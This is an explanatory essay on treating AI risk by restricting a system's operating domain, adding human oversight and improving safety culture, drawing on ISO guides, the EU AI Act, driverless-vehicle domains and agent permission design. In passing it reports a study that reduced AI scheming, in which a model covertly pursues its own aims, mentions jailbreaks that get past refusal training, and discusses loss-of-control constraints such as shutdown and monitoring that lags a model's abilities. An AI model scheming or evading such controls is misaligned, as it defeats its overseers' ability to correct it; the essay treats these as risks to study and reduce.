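# Reducing the risk of AI systems by restricting their use, adding human oversight and improving safety culture

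## What it means to treat a risk

Risk treatment is the part of risk management in which an organisation decides what to do about a risk and then does it. It follows risk assessment, in which the organisation works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Factory owners, insurers and hospital managers have treated risks for decades, and developers and operators of artificial intelligence (AI) now do so too. Their systems range from driverless taxis to coding agents (programs that write and change software with little supervision) and general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are not designed for one particular use.

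When an assessment shows that an AI system is too risky, the obvious response is a technical fix, a change to the model or its software such as retraining the model or adding a filter. Other responses change neither. The operator can narrow the system's operational domain, which defines who may use it, for what tasks and under what conditions. For example, a taxi company might keep its driverless cars off motorways. The operator can also add human oversight by assigning people to monitor the system and intervene when it goes wrong, or improve the organisation's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how its members act on safety concerns. People disagree about how far these measures can replace a technical fix, and about whether anything short of a halt is enough for the strongest models.

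### Risk, hazard and residual risk

Two definitions of risk are in use. The International Organization for Standardization's general standard, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own, so a late product launch counts as much as an injury. Safety engineers prefer the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, which defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give Guide 51 priority for the most advanced AI, where they see protecting human life and physical integrity as the main objective. A company that looks only at its own objectives can deal with a risk by buying insurance, which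 does not make the people its system might injure any safer.

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A heavy delivery robot is a hazard even in a locked shed, but the risk depends on what happens once it is out on the pavement. Schuett (2022) applies these definitions to AI in a legal analysis, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, and quotes the guide's three factors that determine the probability of harm: exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

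Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, and it is rarely zero. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, gives the example of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a spill comes with running the plant at all. The paper's AI example is an experiment by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. With a training method called deliberative alignment, they cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. What is left is residual risk, which the developer can accept or treat further. (Strictly, a rate of bad behaviour is only half of a risk. The other half is what a scheming model could do with the access it has.)

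Treatment aims to bring a system's risk within the risk tolerance, the level that an organisation or regulator has said it must not exceed. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now under revision, states that developers should demonstrate that a system's residual risk does not exceed the tolerance. Each organisation determines its own tolerance under that framework. Guide 51 instead ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society", which a company cannot simply look up. It is hard to set such a level and to test whether a system has reached it.

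### Seven treatment options

ISO Guide 73, a risk management vocabulary from 2009, lists seven things an organisation can do about a risk. *Risk Treatment*, a glossary page from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, reproduces the list, and ISO 31000 has much the same one. The table applies each option to an imaginary company with a coding agent.

| Option | What the company might do |
|---|---|
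| Avoid the risk, by not starting or not continuing the activity | Keep the agent away from its payment software altogether |
| Remove the risk source | Withdraw the agent's password for the live customer database |
| Change the likelihood | Run automatic tests on every change before it takes effect |
| Change the consequences | Back up the database hourly, so that a wrong deletion costs at most an hour's records |
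| Share the risk | Buy insurance, or sign a contract that makes the vendor pay for damage |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Accept that the agent will sometimes write clumsy code for internal tools |
| Take or increase risk to pursue an opportunity | Let the agent apply small security patches without approval, so that customers get them sooner |

Other bodies use shorter lists. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has four options: avoid, limit, transfer and accept. NIST has nearly the same four. Such lists combine removing the source of a risk, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences into one option, although most arguments about AI safety measures are about which of those to attempt. They also omit deliberately taking more risk, as an operator does by loosening a restriction after a good year. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" rather than "treatment"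 to exclude transfer and acceptance, which do not themselves reduce harm. "Treatment" is the better word when the choices include refusing to deploy a system or accepting its faults.

Restriction can take several of these forms. Keeping the agent off the payment software avoids a risk, withdrawing a password removes a source of risk, and capping how many records the agent may delete at once would change the consequences. A human reviewer who checks each change in advance lowers the likelihood of harm, while one who looks a day later can only limit the damage. Safety culture mostly affects whether the company chooses well among these options and whether anybody carries out the choice, rather than being an option itself.

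Guide 73 also warns that treating a risk can create new risks or modify existing ones. For example, hourly backups create more copies of customer data for a thief to find. A reviewer who approves hundreds of changes a day may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The engineers may also test their own work less because they know there is a reviewer. ISO 31000 adds in a note that controls may not have the intended or assumed effect.

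For both reasons, treatment has to end with a reassessment of the risk. In the process Schuett describes, the provider assesses the risk and, if it is acceptable, records the decision and ends the process. Otherwise the provider takes measures, assesses the residual risk and repeats the process. If no measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level, development and deployment must stop. A treatment can also lose its effect over time, which the UK government's guidance gives as a reason to keep repeating the process after launch.

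### The hierarchy of controls

Guide 73 does not rank its options. Workplace safety specialists do rank theirs. The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sets out five levels in order of preference:

1. Elimination: take the hazard away.
2. Substitution: use something safer in its place.
3. Engineering controls: put barriers, ventilation or the like between the hazard and the worker.
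4. Administrative controls: train people, rotate jobs, limit who may enter a dangerous area.
5. Personal protective equipment: hand out gloves, hard hats and respirators.

Elimination, substitution and engineering controls rank above administrative controls and protective equipment because they work without much human involvement, while the other two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, a guard bolted over a saw blade protects a worker who is too tired to follow a rule about keeping hands clear.

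The CDC wrote this hierarchy for physical hazards, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because it separates two kinds of restriction. If a robotaxi's software cannot plan a route outside the area that the company has approved, that restriction resembles an engineering control. It has two features that the CDC looks for in such controls, because users cannot tamper with it and it requires almost no action from them. A sentence in the terms of use that forbids medical advice is an administrative control, and it works only to the extent that people obey it. Human oversight is also an administrative control, almost by definition, as are safety training and most other things that managers do to improve a culture. Anyone who applies the hierarchy literally will therefore rank oversight and culture low.

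A technical fix to an AI model does not automatically rank at the top. A printer who changes to plant-based ink no longer has solvent in the workshop, but a developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests usually still has a model that could fulfil them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* therefore treats training on human feedback as risk reduction, because users can still find jailbreaks, prompts that get round the training. Only leaving the system unused, or never giving it the dangerous ability, fully eliminates the risk. The CDC also notes that elimination and substitution are easiest at the design stage and can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process. An operator whose system is already in use may have to start with lower-ranked measures, at least while its engineers prepare something better.

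### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

European law also sets an order of measures. Article 9 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout a system's life. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and robot-assisted surgery.

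Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information, and where appropriate training, to deployers, the organisations that put the system to use. Schuett, who wrote about the 2021 draft, traces this order to Guide 51, where the steps are inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. In his example, the provider of a language model that produces toxic text fine-tunes it (trains it further on chosen examples), adds a safety filter if that is not enough, and then informs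 and trains the users.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts the technical fix first. Restrictions on use enter at more than one point, starting with the provider's statement of the system's intended purpose. The assessment covers the risks of that purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A narrower purpose means fewer risks to assess, but a provider cannot avoid assessing a foreseeable use by leaving it out of the stated purpose. Human oversight has its own provision, Article 14. Article 9 does not mention safety culture. Paragraph 3 partly explains this by limiting the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The article therefore largely excludes problems such as hospital managers dismissing complaints about a system. NIST's voluntary framework is broader and includes a specified scope of application, defined processes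 for human oversight, and policies that foster a "safety-first mindset".

Article 9 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest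 are still in preparation, so providers have little official guidance on what "acceptable" means. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act, and Article 9 affects them only when they are part of a high-risk system.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula helps in comparing measures. It is an illustration, and nobody should expect to calculate the risk of a real system with it:

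expected harm = number of actions × chance of a harmful error × chance that nobody catches it × severity

Suppose the coding agent makes 10,000 changes a month, one in 1,000 contains a harmful error, the checks miss 30% of those errors, and each missed error costs €5,000. Expected harm is then 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 × €5,000, or €15,000 a month. Restriction can reduce the number of actions, the chance of error (by keeping the agent to tasks it does well) and the severity (by keeping it away from systems where errors would cost the most). Oversight reduces the share of errors that are missed. If the company takes away half of the agent's tasks, and these were as risky as the rest, expected harm falls to €7,500 a month. If better reviewing also cuts the missed share to 15%, it falls to €3,750. The same arithmetic helps explain the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that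 current techniques have flaws but can protect much better when layered.

The arithmetic holds only if changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, which may well be false. If retraining halves the error rate to one in 2,000, reviewers might relax because they see errors half as often, and miss 60% of them instead of 30%. Expected harm would then return to €15,000, and the company would have paid for retraining without any reduction in expected harm.

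An average also hides the difference between frequent small losses and a rare disaster, and crude scoring makes this worse. The UK government's toolkit has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Every probability below 5% gets a likelihood score of 1, so a catastrophe scores 5 before any weighting, whether its probability is 4% or one in a million. A near-certain event with negligible impact also scores 5.

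Safety culture affects every factor. It influences whether managers keep to a restriction when a deadline is close and whether reviewers get enough time to read what they approve. It also affects how accurate the estimates are, because if employees keep quiet about mistakes, the recorded error rate can fall while the actual rate rises.

### Which measures people propose, and where they disagree

Safety culture is also hard to find in the catalogues. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 proposed measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025, and sorted all but 16 into four categories. Governance and oversight has 248 measures. Operational process, which includes access management and staged deployment, is the largest category, with 295 according to an earlier write-up of the same project (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Mapping AI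 Risk Mitigations*, 2025). These two categories make up about two-thirds of the total. Most of the rest are technical and security measures or transparency measures. The frameworks rarely mention model alignment, the attempt to make a model act on human values and intentions.

The researchers do not treat these counts as a guide to how important the measures are or to what organisations do. Some labels are also loose. For example, 125 measures count as "risk management", and the researchers worry that an organisation could do almost anything and claim that label. They also admit that sorting observable actions favours what an outsider can see over conditions such as a good safety culture. The catalogue is therefore evidence of what the frameworks' writers thought worth proposing, but it does not show which measures reduce harm.

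There are roughly four views on how to treat a risk from an AI system, and few people hold only one. Some would restrict the system's use, since an operator can keep it away from a task without understanding why it fails there. Others would add human oversight, because they want to keep the system's usefulness and think that spending money on catching errors achieves more than giving up tasks. Others would start by reorganising the company or agency, because its members choose the restrictions, staff the reviews and supply the risk estimates. The fourth view is that none of this is adequate where a single uncaught error could be catastrophic, so developers must change the system itself until such errors almost never occur, and stop if they cannot.

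## The case for restricting what a system may do

People who favour restriction start from the rule that a system should be used only where someone has shown that it works. Vehicle-safety engineers, medical-device regulators and researchers in systems safety (the study of how accidents arise from the way people, machines and organisations interact) all hold some version of this rule. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. For example, a driverless car that nobody has tested in snow should stay off the road when it snows, even though it might well cope.

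Supporters argue that an operator can restrict a system today and lift the restriction once test results justify it, while retraining may take months and may not work. Waymo restricts its robotaxis in this way, and some developers restrict who may use their strongest models. Supporters do not claim that restriction improves the system itself.

### The operational design domain

The idea is most developed in road transport. SAE J3016, the engineering association SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation, calls it the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, reproduces the definition as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of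 certain traffic and road features. Only a vehicle at Level 5, the top of the scale, has an unlimited domain. The international standard for specifying domains, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, therefore applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, where vehicles drive themselves within limits.

Domains vary widely. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from an association that writes standards for vehicle development, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, which may follow set city routes among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that works only on dry, divided four-lane roads. A short domain for an imaginary shuttle might read:

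- **Place:** the mapped loop between the railway station and the hospital
- **Roads:** paved streets with a 30 km/h limit and no roadworks
- **Speed:** up to 25 km/h
- **Weather:** dry or light rain, visibility above 150 metres, road surface above 3°C
- **Time:** daylight only
- **Other road users:** cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no police officers directing traffic

In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for engineers, Hawkins traces limits on operating conditions to two kinds of weakness. A vehicle may fail to perceive its surroundings, for instance when low sun dazzles its cameras, or fail to act reliably, for instance when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance. If engineers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the stated conditions, they may have to narrow them further.

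Regulators have adopted the approach. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules, described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), require manufacturers to describe the domain in which the system will operate, including its geography, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft sets no numerical performance threshold, and a manufacturer that cannot make its case for a whole city may still be able to do so by restricting the domain to a single route.

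### Limits, detection and a safe state

Writing down a limit is not enough to make a vehicle safe. Hawkins requires engineers to define the limits explicitly and to show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state.

The first difficulty is deciding what the description should include. If it omits a condition that matters, nobody may test for that condition. A description that covers everything becomes too large to use, so Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse one and adding detail where experience shows that the vehicle is sensitive. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) points out that the description depends on human understanding of how conditions vary. This is a weakness with machine learning, since a model may be sensitive to something that no engineer thought to list.

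Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the system to respond. The shuttle can measure thickening fog and slow down, but at 25 km/h it covers about seven metres a second and may drive onto a patch of ice before any sensor registers it. The sample domain therefore stops at 3°C instead of freezing point, which leaves a margin for late detection.

For vehicles, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) presents the SAE J3016 definition, which is a condition to which a user or the system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. Stopping may not be enough, because a shuttle that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*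 (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets separate performance requirements for driving at the edge of the domain and for the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the standard requires a Level 3 system to carry out such a manoeuvre if the person who should take over does not.

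### Medical devices and software agents

In medicine, the nearest equivalent is a device's intended use, which covers its purpose, the patients it is for and who may operate it. The manufacturer states the intended use, and the regulator judges the evidence for that use only. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one named camera. Another camera might produce images unlike any in the clinical trial. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no diagnosis, and the clinic can retake them or send the patient to a specialist.

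A medical device's intended use is a looser restriction than a shuttle's mapped route. The manufacturer may not market the device for any other purpose, but American doctors may lawfully use an approved device "off-label", outside its stated purpose. Passengers cannot send a shuttle anywhere else if its software contains only one route.

Software agents need limits on their actions as well as on the conditions they operate in. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank describe each agent's scope as S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is how far the agent acts without a person, O is its operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. Each element implies a test that the agent can fail. For example, the claim about actions is false if the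 agent's credentials allow any class of action outside A⁺, even if the agent has never taken such an action.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading records and drafting text rank near the bottom of this scale. A message to a customer is hard to take back, a released payment is irreversible, and changing access permissions is irreversible and creates further risk. By this measure alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is safer than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, though this can change when sensitive data is involved.

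*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-support agent that can use only reservation tools, such as ticket lookup and refunds, and has no internet access. The table shows a possible domain for this agent.

| Part of the restriction | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Users | Customers who have logged in and hold a booking |
| Tools | Ticket lookup and refund only |
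| Data | That customer's bookings, without card numbers |
| Spending | €300 per refund and €5,000 a day in total |
| Reversible actions only | Each refund waits an hour, during which staff can cancel it |
| Signs that the agent is leaving its domain | A request about anything else, or a booking it cannot find |
| Safe state | Cancel pending refunds and pass the case to staff |

Detection is harder here than on the road, because no sensor measures whether a request is off topic. Hsu and colleagues say a market-research agent should refuse an instruction to act on margin calls (a broker's demands for more collateral), so the agent has to recognise that the request is outside its job. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests that ability. It turns each language model into 21 single-purpose agents and sends them requests from outside their purpose, some plain and some disguised. It also sends legitimate requests,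 since an agent that refused everything would never leave its domain but would be useless.

### Why restriction reduces risk

Restricting a system to a smaller domain reduces the number of hazards and lets assessors list a larger share of them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a stated domain, the risk of a general-purpose model is intractable to evaluate because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose, and Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. Developers now test models for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, without fixing a use in advance. These tests partly answer the objection, but they cover only the dangers that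 someone thought to test for.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. A system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still injure people, so even a successful technical fix does not settle where the system should be used.

Restriction also makes tests more informative. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 hours of test driving. Six road types, five kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and four speed bands make 360 combinations, with about 28 hours for each. The shuttle's domain might contain only two of those combinations, with 5,000 hours for each. As a rule of thumb, *n* hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. If no failures occurred, the tests would therefore rule out rates worse than about one failure in nine hours for each combination in the wide domain, compared with one in 1,700 hours for each in the shuttle's.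 Neither figure would satisfy a regulator. The real gap is also smaller, because good driving on one dry street is some evidence about the next, but the same amount of testing still supports a much stronger claim about the smaller domain.

Third, restriction can limit the consequences of errors even when nobody knows how often the model errs, an advantage that retraining lacks. The airline's agent cannot refund more than €5,000 in a day, even if a misunderstanding, a software bug or a fraudster causes it to issue refunds it shouldn't. The cap works only if the payment software enforces it and the agent cannot change it. It also covers only refunds, so the agent could still reveal a customer's travel plans to a stranger.

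How much usefulness an operator gives up for these gains depends on how unevenly the risk is spread across tasks. When all the coding agent's tasks were equally risky, the company had to give up half the work to halve the expected harm. If 1,000 of the agent's 10,000 monthly changes touch the payment system and account for half the expected harm, the company can get the same reduction by forbidding only those changes, a tenth of the work. Restriction is worthwhile where the operator can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous.

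### Single-task models and restricted general-purpose models

Two systems with the same stated domain can carry different risks, depending on what the underlying models can do. The software that examines retinas can produce only a few results, so no one can trick it into writing a computer virus. The airline's agent probably runs on a general-purpose language model, which may be able to write one. Instructions, filters and missing tools restrict what the agent does, but they don't remove the model's underlying abilities. In the hierarchy of controls, choosing the single-task model resembles substitution, while restricting the general-purpose one is an engineering control at best.

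As with the robotaxi's route planner, withholding a tool restricts a system more reliably than telling it not to use the tool, because the restriction does not depend on obedience. On platforms where bank staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues want forbidden classes of action to be unavailable in the software, not merely prohibited by policy. They also warn that limiting each agent is not enough to limit what a team of agents can do. One agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so that together they do something none of them has permission to do alone.

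An operator could avoid much of this by using single-task models wherever possible. That is sensible for reading retinal images, but an airline's customers write in many languages and about several problems at once. General-purpose models are popular because they can handle such messages, so many operators will want one and will have to rely on restricting what it may do.

### Limits that tighten as models improve

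AI agents used within AI companies often have broad powers, including write access to the company's code. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied this case using methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries. One method is to list the losses a company wants to avoid, identify the states of the whole system that could lead to them, and write a constraint to rule out each state. They applied it to a generic developer reconstructed from public documents.

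One constraint is that an AI system must not receive problems outside its "validated operational profile", whose boundaries the company must define and enforce. If the system ends up outside them anyway, the company must detect this and either halt the task or continue in a reduced mode with closer oversight. These requirements for an agent that writes software are the same as those for the shuttle.

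Safeguards must also match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. If the model outgrows them, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to work that the existing ones can cover. Engineers tend to give a higher-scoring new model longer tasks and more access, but monitoring tuned to the old model may miss the new one's mistakes. A jump in ability is therefore a reason to tighten limits until the safeguards catch up.

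Under the remaining constraints, an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, and should lose any others before it can use them. If it acts faster than overseers can intervene, the company must slow it down or hold back its output. Rollback and shutdown must be possible at every point. This last requirement is difficult to meet because stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself do damage, for example when it has deleted the old files but not yet written the new ones.

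Hsu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to banks' use of AI agents. In their approach, a claim that an agent is reliable expires after a set period, or sooner if the bank lets the agent take a more consequential class of action, removes a critical control or changes the model in a way that could alter its tested behaviour.

None of this is evidence that restrictions work, because Carlucci and colleagues derived their requirements from a model of a company, without operational data, and say they have not confirmed the hazards in practice. Their more concrete finding is that the published safety frameworks name an official who may widen deployment, by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. They acknowledge that such a person may exist without being mentioned publicly, but if not, there is no one to carry out the rule about tightening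 limits.

### What restriction costs

Every excluded use is a lost benefit, and often a large one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that organisations usually get an agent through risk assessment by constraining its actions until they fit a traditional assessment, which lists every activity in advance. This allows some valuable uses, but they tend to be narrow and procedural. A general digital worker does not fit such an assessment, because its appeal is that nobody has to list its tasks. The paper suggests that the organisation could instead approve each of the agent's plans rather than the agent as a whole, or treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence accumulates. The comparison with an apprentice is imperfect, since nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable for what it does.

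Restriction can also move risk elsewhere. When a self-driving shuttle stops running in heavy rain, some of its passengers drive instead, and if they drive worse in the rain than the shuttle would have, the restriction increases the number of injuries. A full assessment has to compare the system with whatever people use in its place. The rule that a system should operate only where someone has shown that it works does not require that comparison. Defenders of the rule can correctly reply that nobody knows how the shuttle would have performed in the rain, but that is also a reason to test it under controlled conditions.

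Users may also work around the limits. An employee whose approved agent cannot open the customer database may paste the records into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no limits or logs. Others will ask for exceptions, and the tighter the original limits, the more often they will have a good reason to ask. Carlucci and colleagues describe how these exceptions could accumulate over months in an AI company. Each one makes sense on its own, but productivity pressure and growing trust both push toward looser limits.

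## The case for more human oversight

An AI system can cause harms that nobody anticipated, even inside a well-chosen operational domain. Advocates of more human oversight would let the system operate but assign people to monitor it, correct it and, if necessary, stop it.

Imagine an insurer whose AI system decides household claims. A family loses everything in a flood, and the system follows its instructions and refuses the claim because there are no receipts. Its engineers didn't foresee that a flood could destroy the receipts along with the property, but a claims handler who reads the file will see the problem. She can also ask how many other flood victims the system has refused.

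Fairness is hard to specify completely. A bank can forbid its model to use an applicant's religion, but it cannot list every personal circumstance that ought to count. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of a loan officer who makes the final decision and allows for circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship. The officer can also suspend the model if it turns out to be biased.

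Supporters also want a person to be responsible for decisions. Unlike an AI, a claims handler can answer to a manager or a court for refusing a claim. The weakness of this argument is that the person nearest to the machine can take the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. Scholars call this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is fair to hold an overseer responsible only if she had the time, information and power to act.

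### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This working definition came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

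This definition excludes some things that organisations call oversight. A customer who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer, because nobody gave her the job. An employee who watches a dashboard but cannot intervene is only monitoring the system.

Gaube and colleagues also describe what effective oversight requires. To monitor a system, overseers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention must still be feasible. In the flood case, the claims handler has to receive the file, notice the refusal and recognise that it is wrong. She then needs permission to overturn it, and time to do so before the family runs out of money. If each of these five conditions is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are met only 59% of the time.

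Oversight can take place in at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns. A designer notices that the system's accuracy is drifting and retrains it, or changes how the hospital uses it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to insist on retraining.

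The layers are connected, since the radiologist can report a recurring error to the designer. More oversight therefore does not have to mean more people checking individual decisions. If the insurer's system refuses 12% of claims from one district and 8% from a similar one, reviewers will not see the difference in any single file, and an analyst comparing refusal rates may do more good than ten more claims handlers.

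Human oversight can also have different aims. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires overseers to recognise a wrong output that the system presents as normal and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which people and AI together perform better than either would alone.

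Synergy is harder to achieve than error detection because overseers also make mistakes. Suppose the insurer's system decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors but also overturns 40 of the correct decisions. She has caught most of the errors, but only 940 decisions are now correct. Her review could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrected were much more serious than the ones she introduced, but the insurer can't know this if it counts only her corrections.

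Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed gaps in the planned oversight, but they did not measure whether the oversight reduced harm.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Engineers and regulators often describe oversight by where the person stands in relation to the system. Kandikatla and Radeljić define three arrangements:

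- **Human in the loop:** a person validates or corrects the system's outputs before they take effect.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts on its own while people supervise it and step in when something looks wrong.
- **Human in command:** people keep the final say, the system only supports their decisions, and they control when and how anyone uses it at all.

They propose matching each arrangement to a level of risk, using a matrix they adapted from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. One side of the matrix is the model's influence, meaning how much weight its output has compared with other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which covers the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error in time.

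| Model's influence | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk: in the loop | Medium-high risk: in the loop | High risk: in command |
| Medium | Low-medium risk: on the loop | Medium risk: in the loop | Medium-high risk: in the loop |
| Low | Low risk: on the loop | Low-medium risk: on the loop | Medium risk: in the loop |

Software that schedules hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so staff can supervise it on the loop. A model that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequences, so a counsellor should talk to the student before acting on its prediction. Automated loan approval has high influence and high consequences, so a loan officer should be in command.

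The matrix gives organisations a reason to spend more effort on some systems than on others, but it is rough. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign credit approval to human-in-the-loop oversight in one passage and to human-in-command oversight in their worked example. The two are close, since a person decides each case in both, and human-in-command oversight mainly adds control over whether the bank uses the model.

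The matrix also leaves out speed. Kandikatla and Radeljić would have a person confirm or control a driverless car's safety-critical manoeuvres, such as collision avoidance. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a car that waited for a person's approval to brake in an emergency would often crash. It is safer to let the car brake and have engineers study the records afterwards. Higher stakes call for more oversight, but that doesn't always mean a person must approve each action.

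### The parts of oversight intensity

People in the loop can differ widely in how much they check. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a claim and one who clicks "approve" after three seconds both count as being in the loop. An organisation that wants more oversight can adjust at least six things, shown here for the insurer.

| Part | Light setting | Heavy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions reviewed | One claim in 100, chosen at random | Every claim |
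| Timing | A week after the decision | Before the customer hears anything |
| Time per review | 15 seconds | Ten minutes with the whole file |
| Expertise | Temporary staff with a checklist | Experienced handlers who know the system's usual errors |
| Independence | The reviewer sees the system's answer first and has a daily quota | The reviewer decides first and reports to a different manager |
| Power to stop | The reviewer can add a comment | The reviewer can overturn decisions and suspend the system |

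A heavy setting in one row does not make up for a very light one in another. Reviewers who can only add comments cannot block a wrong decision, even if they spend ten minutes reading every claim. The right time for a review depends on how easily the insurer can undo the decision. It can reverse a wrongful refusal a week later with an apology, but it may never recover money paid to a fraudster.

Independence matters most when an organisation adds a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both. In practice, each may assume the other is checking properly. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they applied their template to hiring, because the plan named two overseers without clearly dividing responsibility between them. They also warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the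 AI's output quickly.

### The cost of checking 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose the insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day, every day of the year, and a person reviews each one for two minutes. That takes about 333 hours a day. If a reviewer can stay attentive for six hours a shift, which is probably optimistic, the insurer needs 56 reviewers on duty each day. Each works five days out of seven and is absent for perhaps 15% of those, so the insurer has to employ about 92. At €50,000 a year each, they cost €4.6 million a year, or roughly €1.26 per claim.

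Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how often errors occur and how expensive they are. If one decision in 1,000 contains an error that costs €5,000, the average loss is €5 per claim, and the reviewers cover their cost if they prevent about a quarter of that loss. If each error cost €50 instead, the average loss would be €0.05 per claim, and the same review would cost more than it could save.

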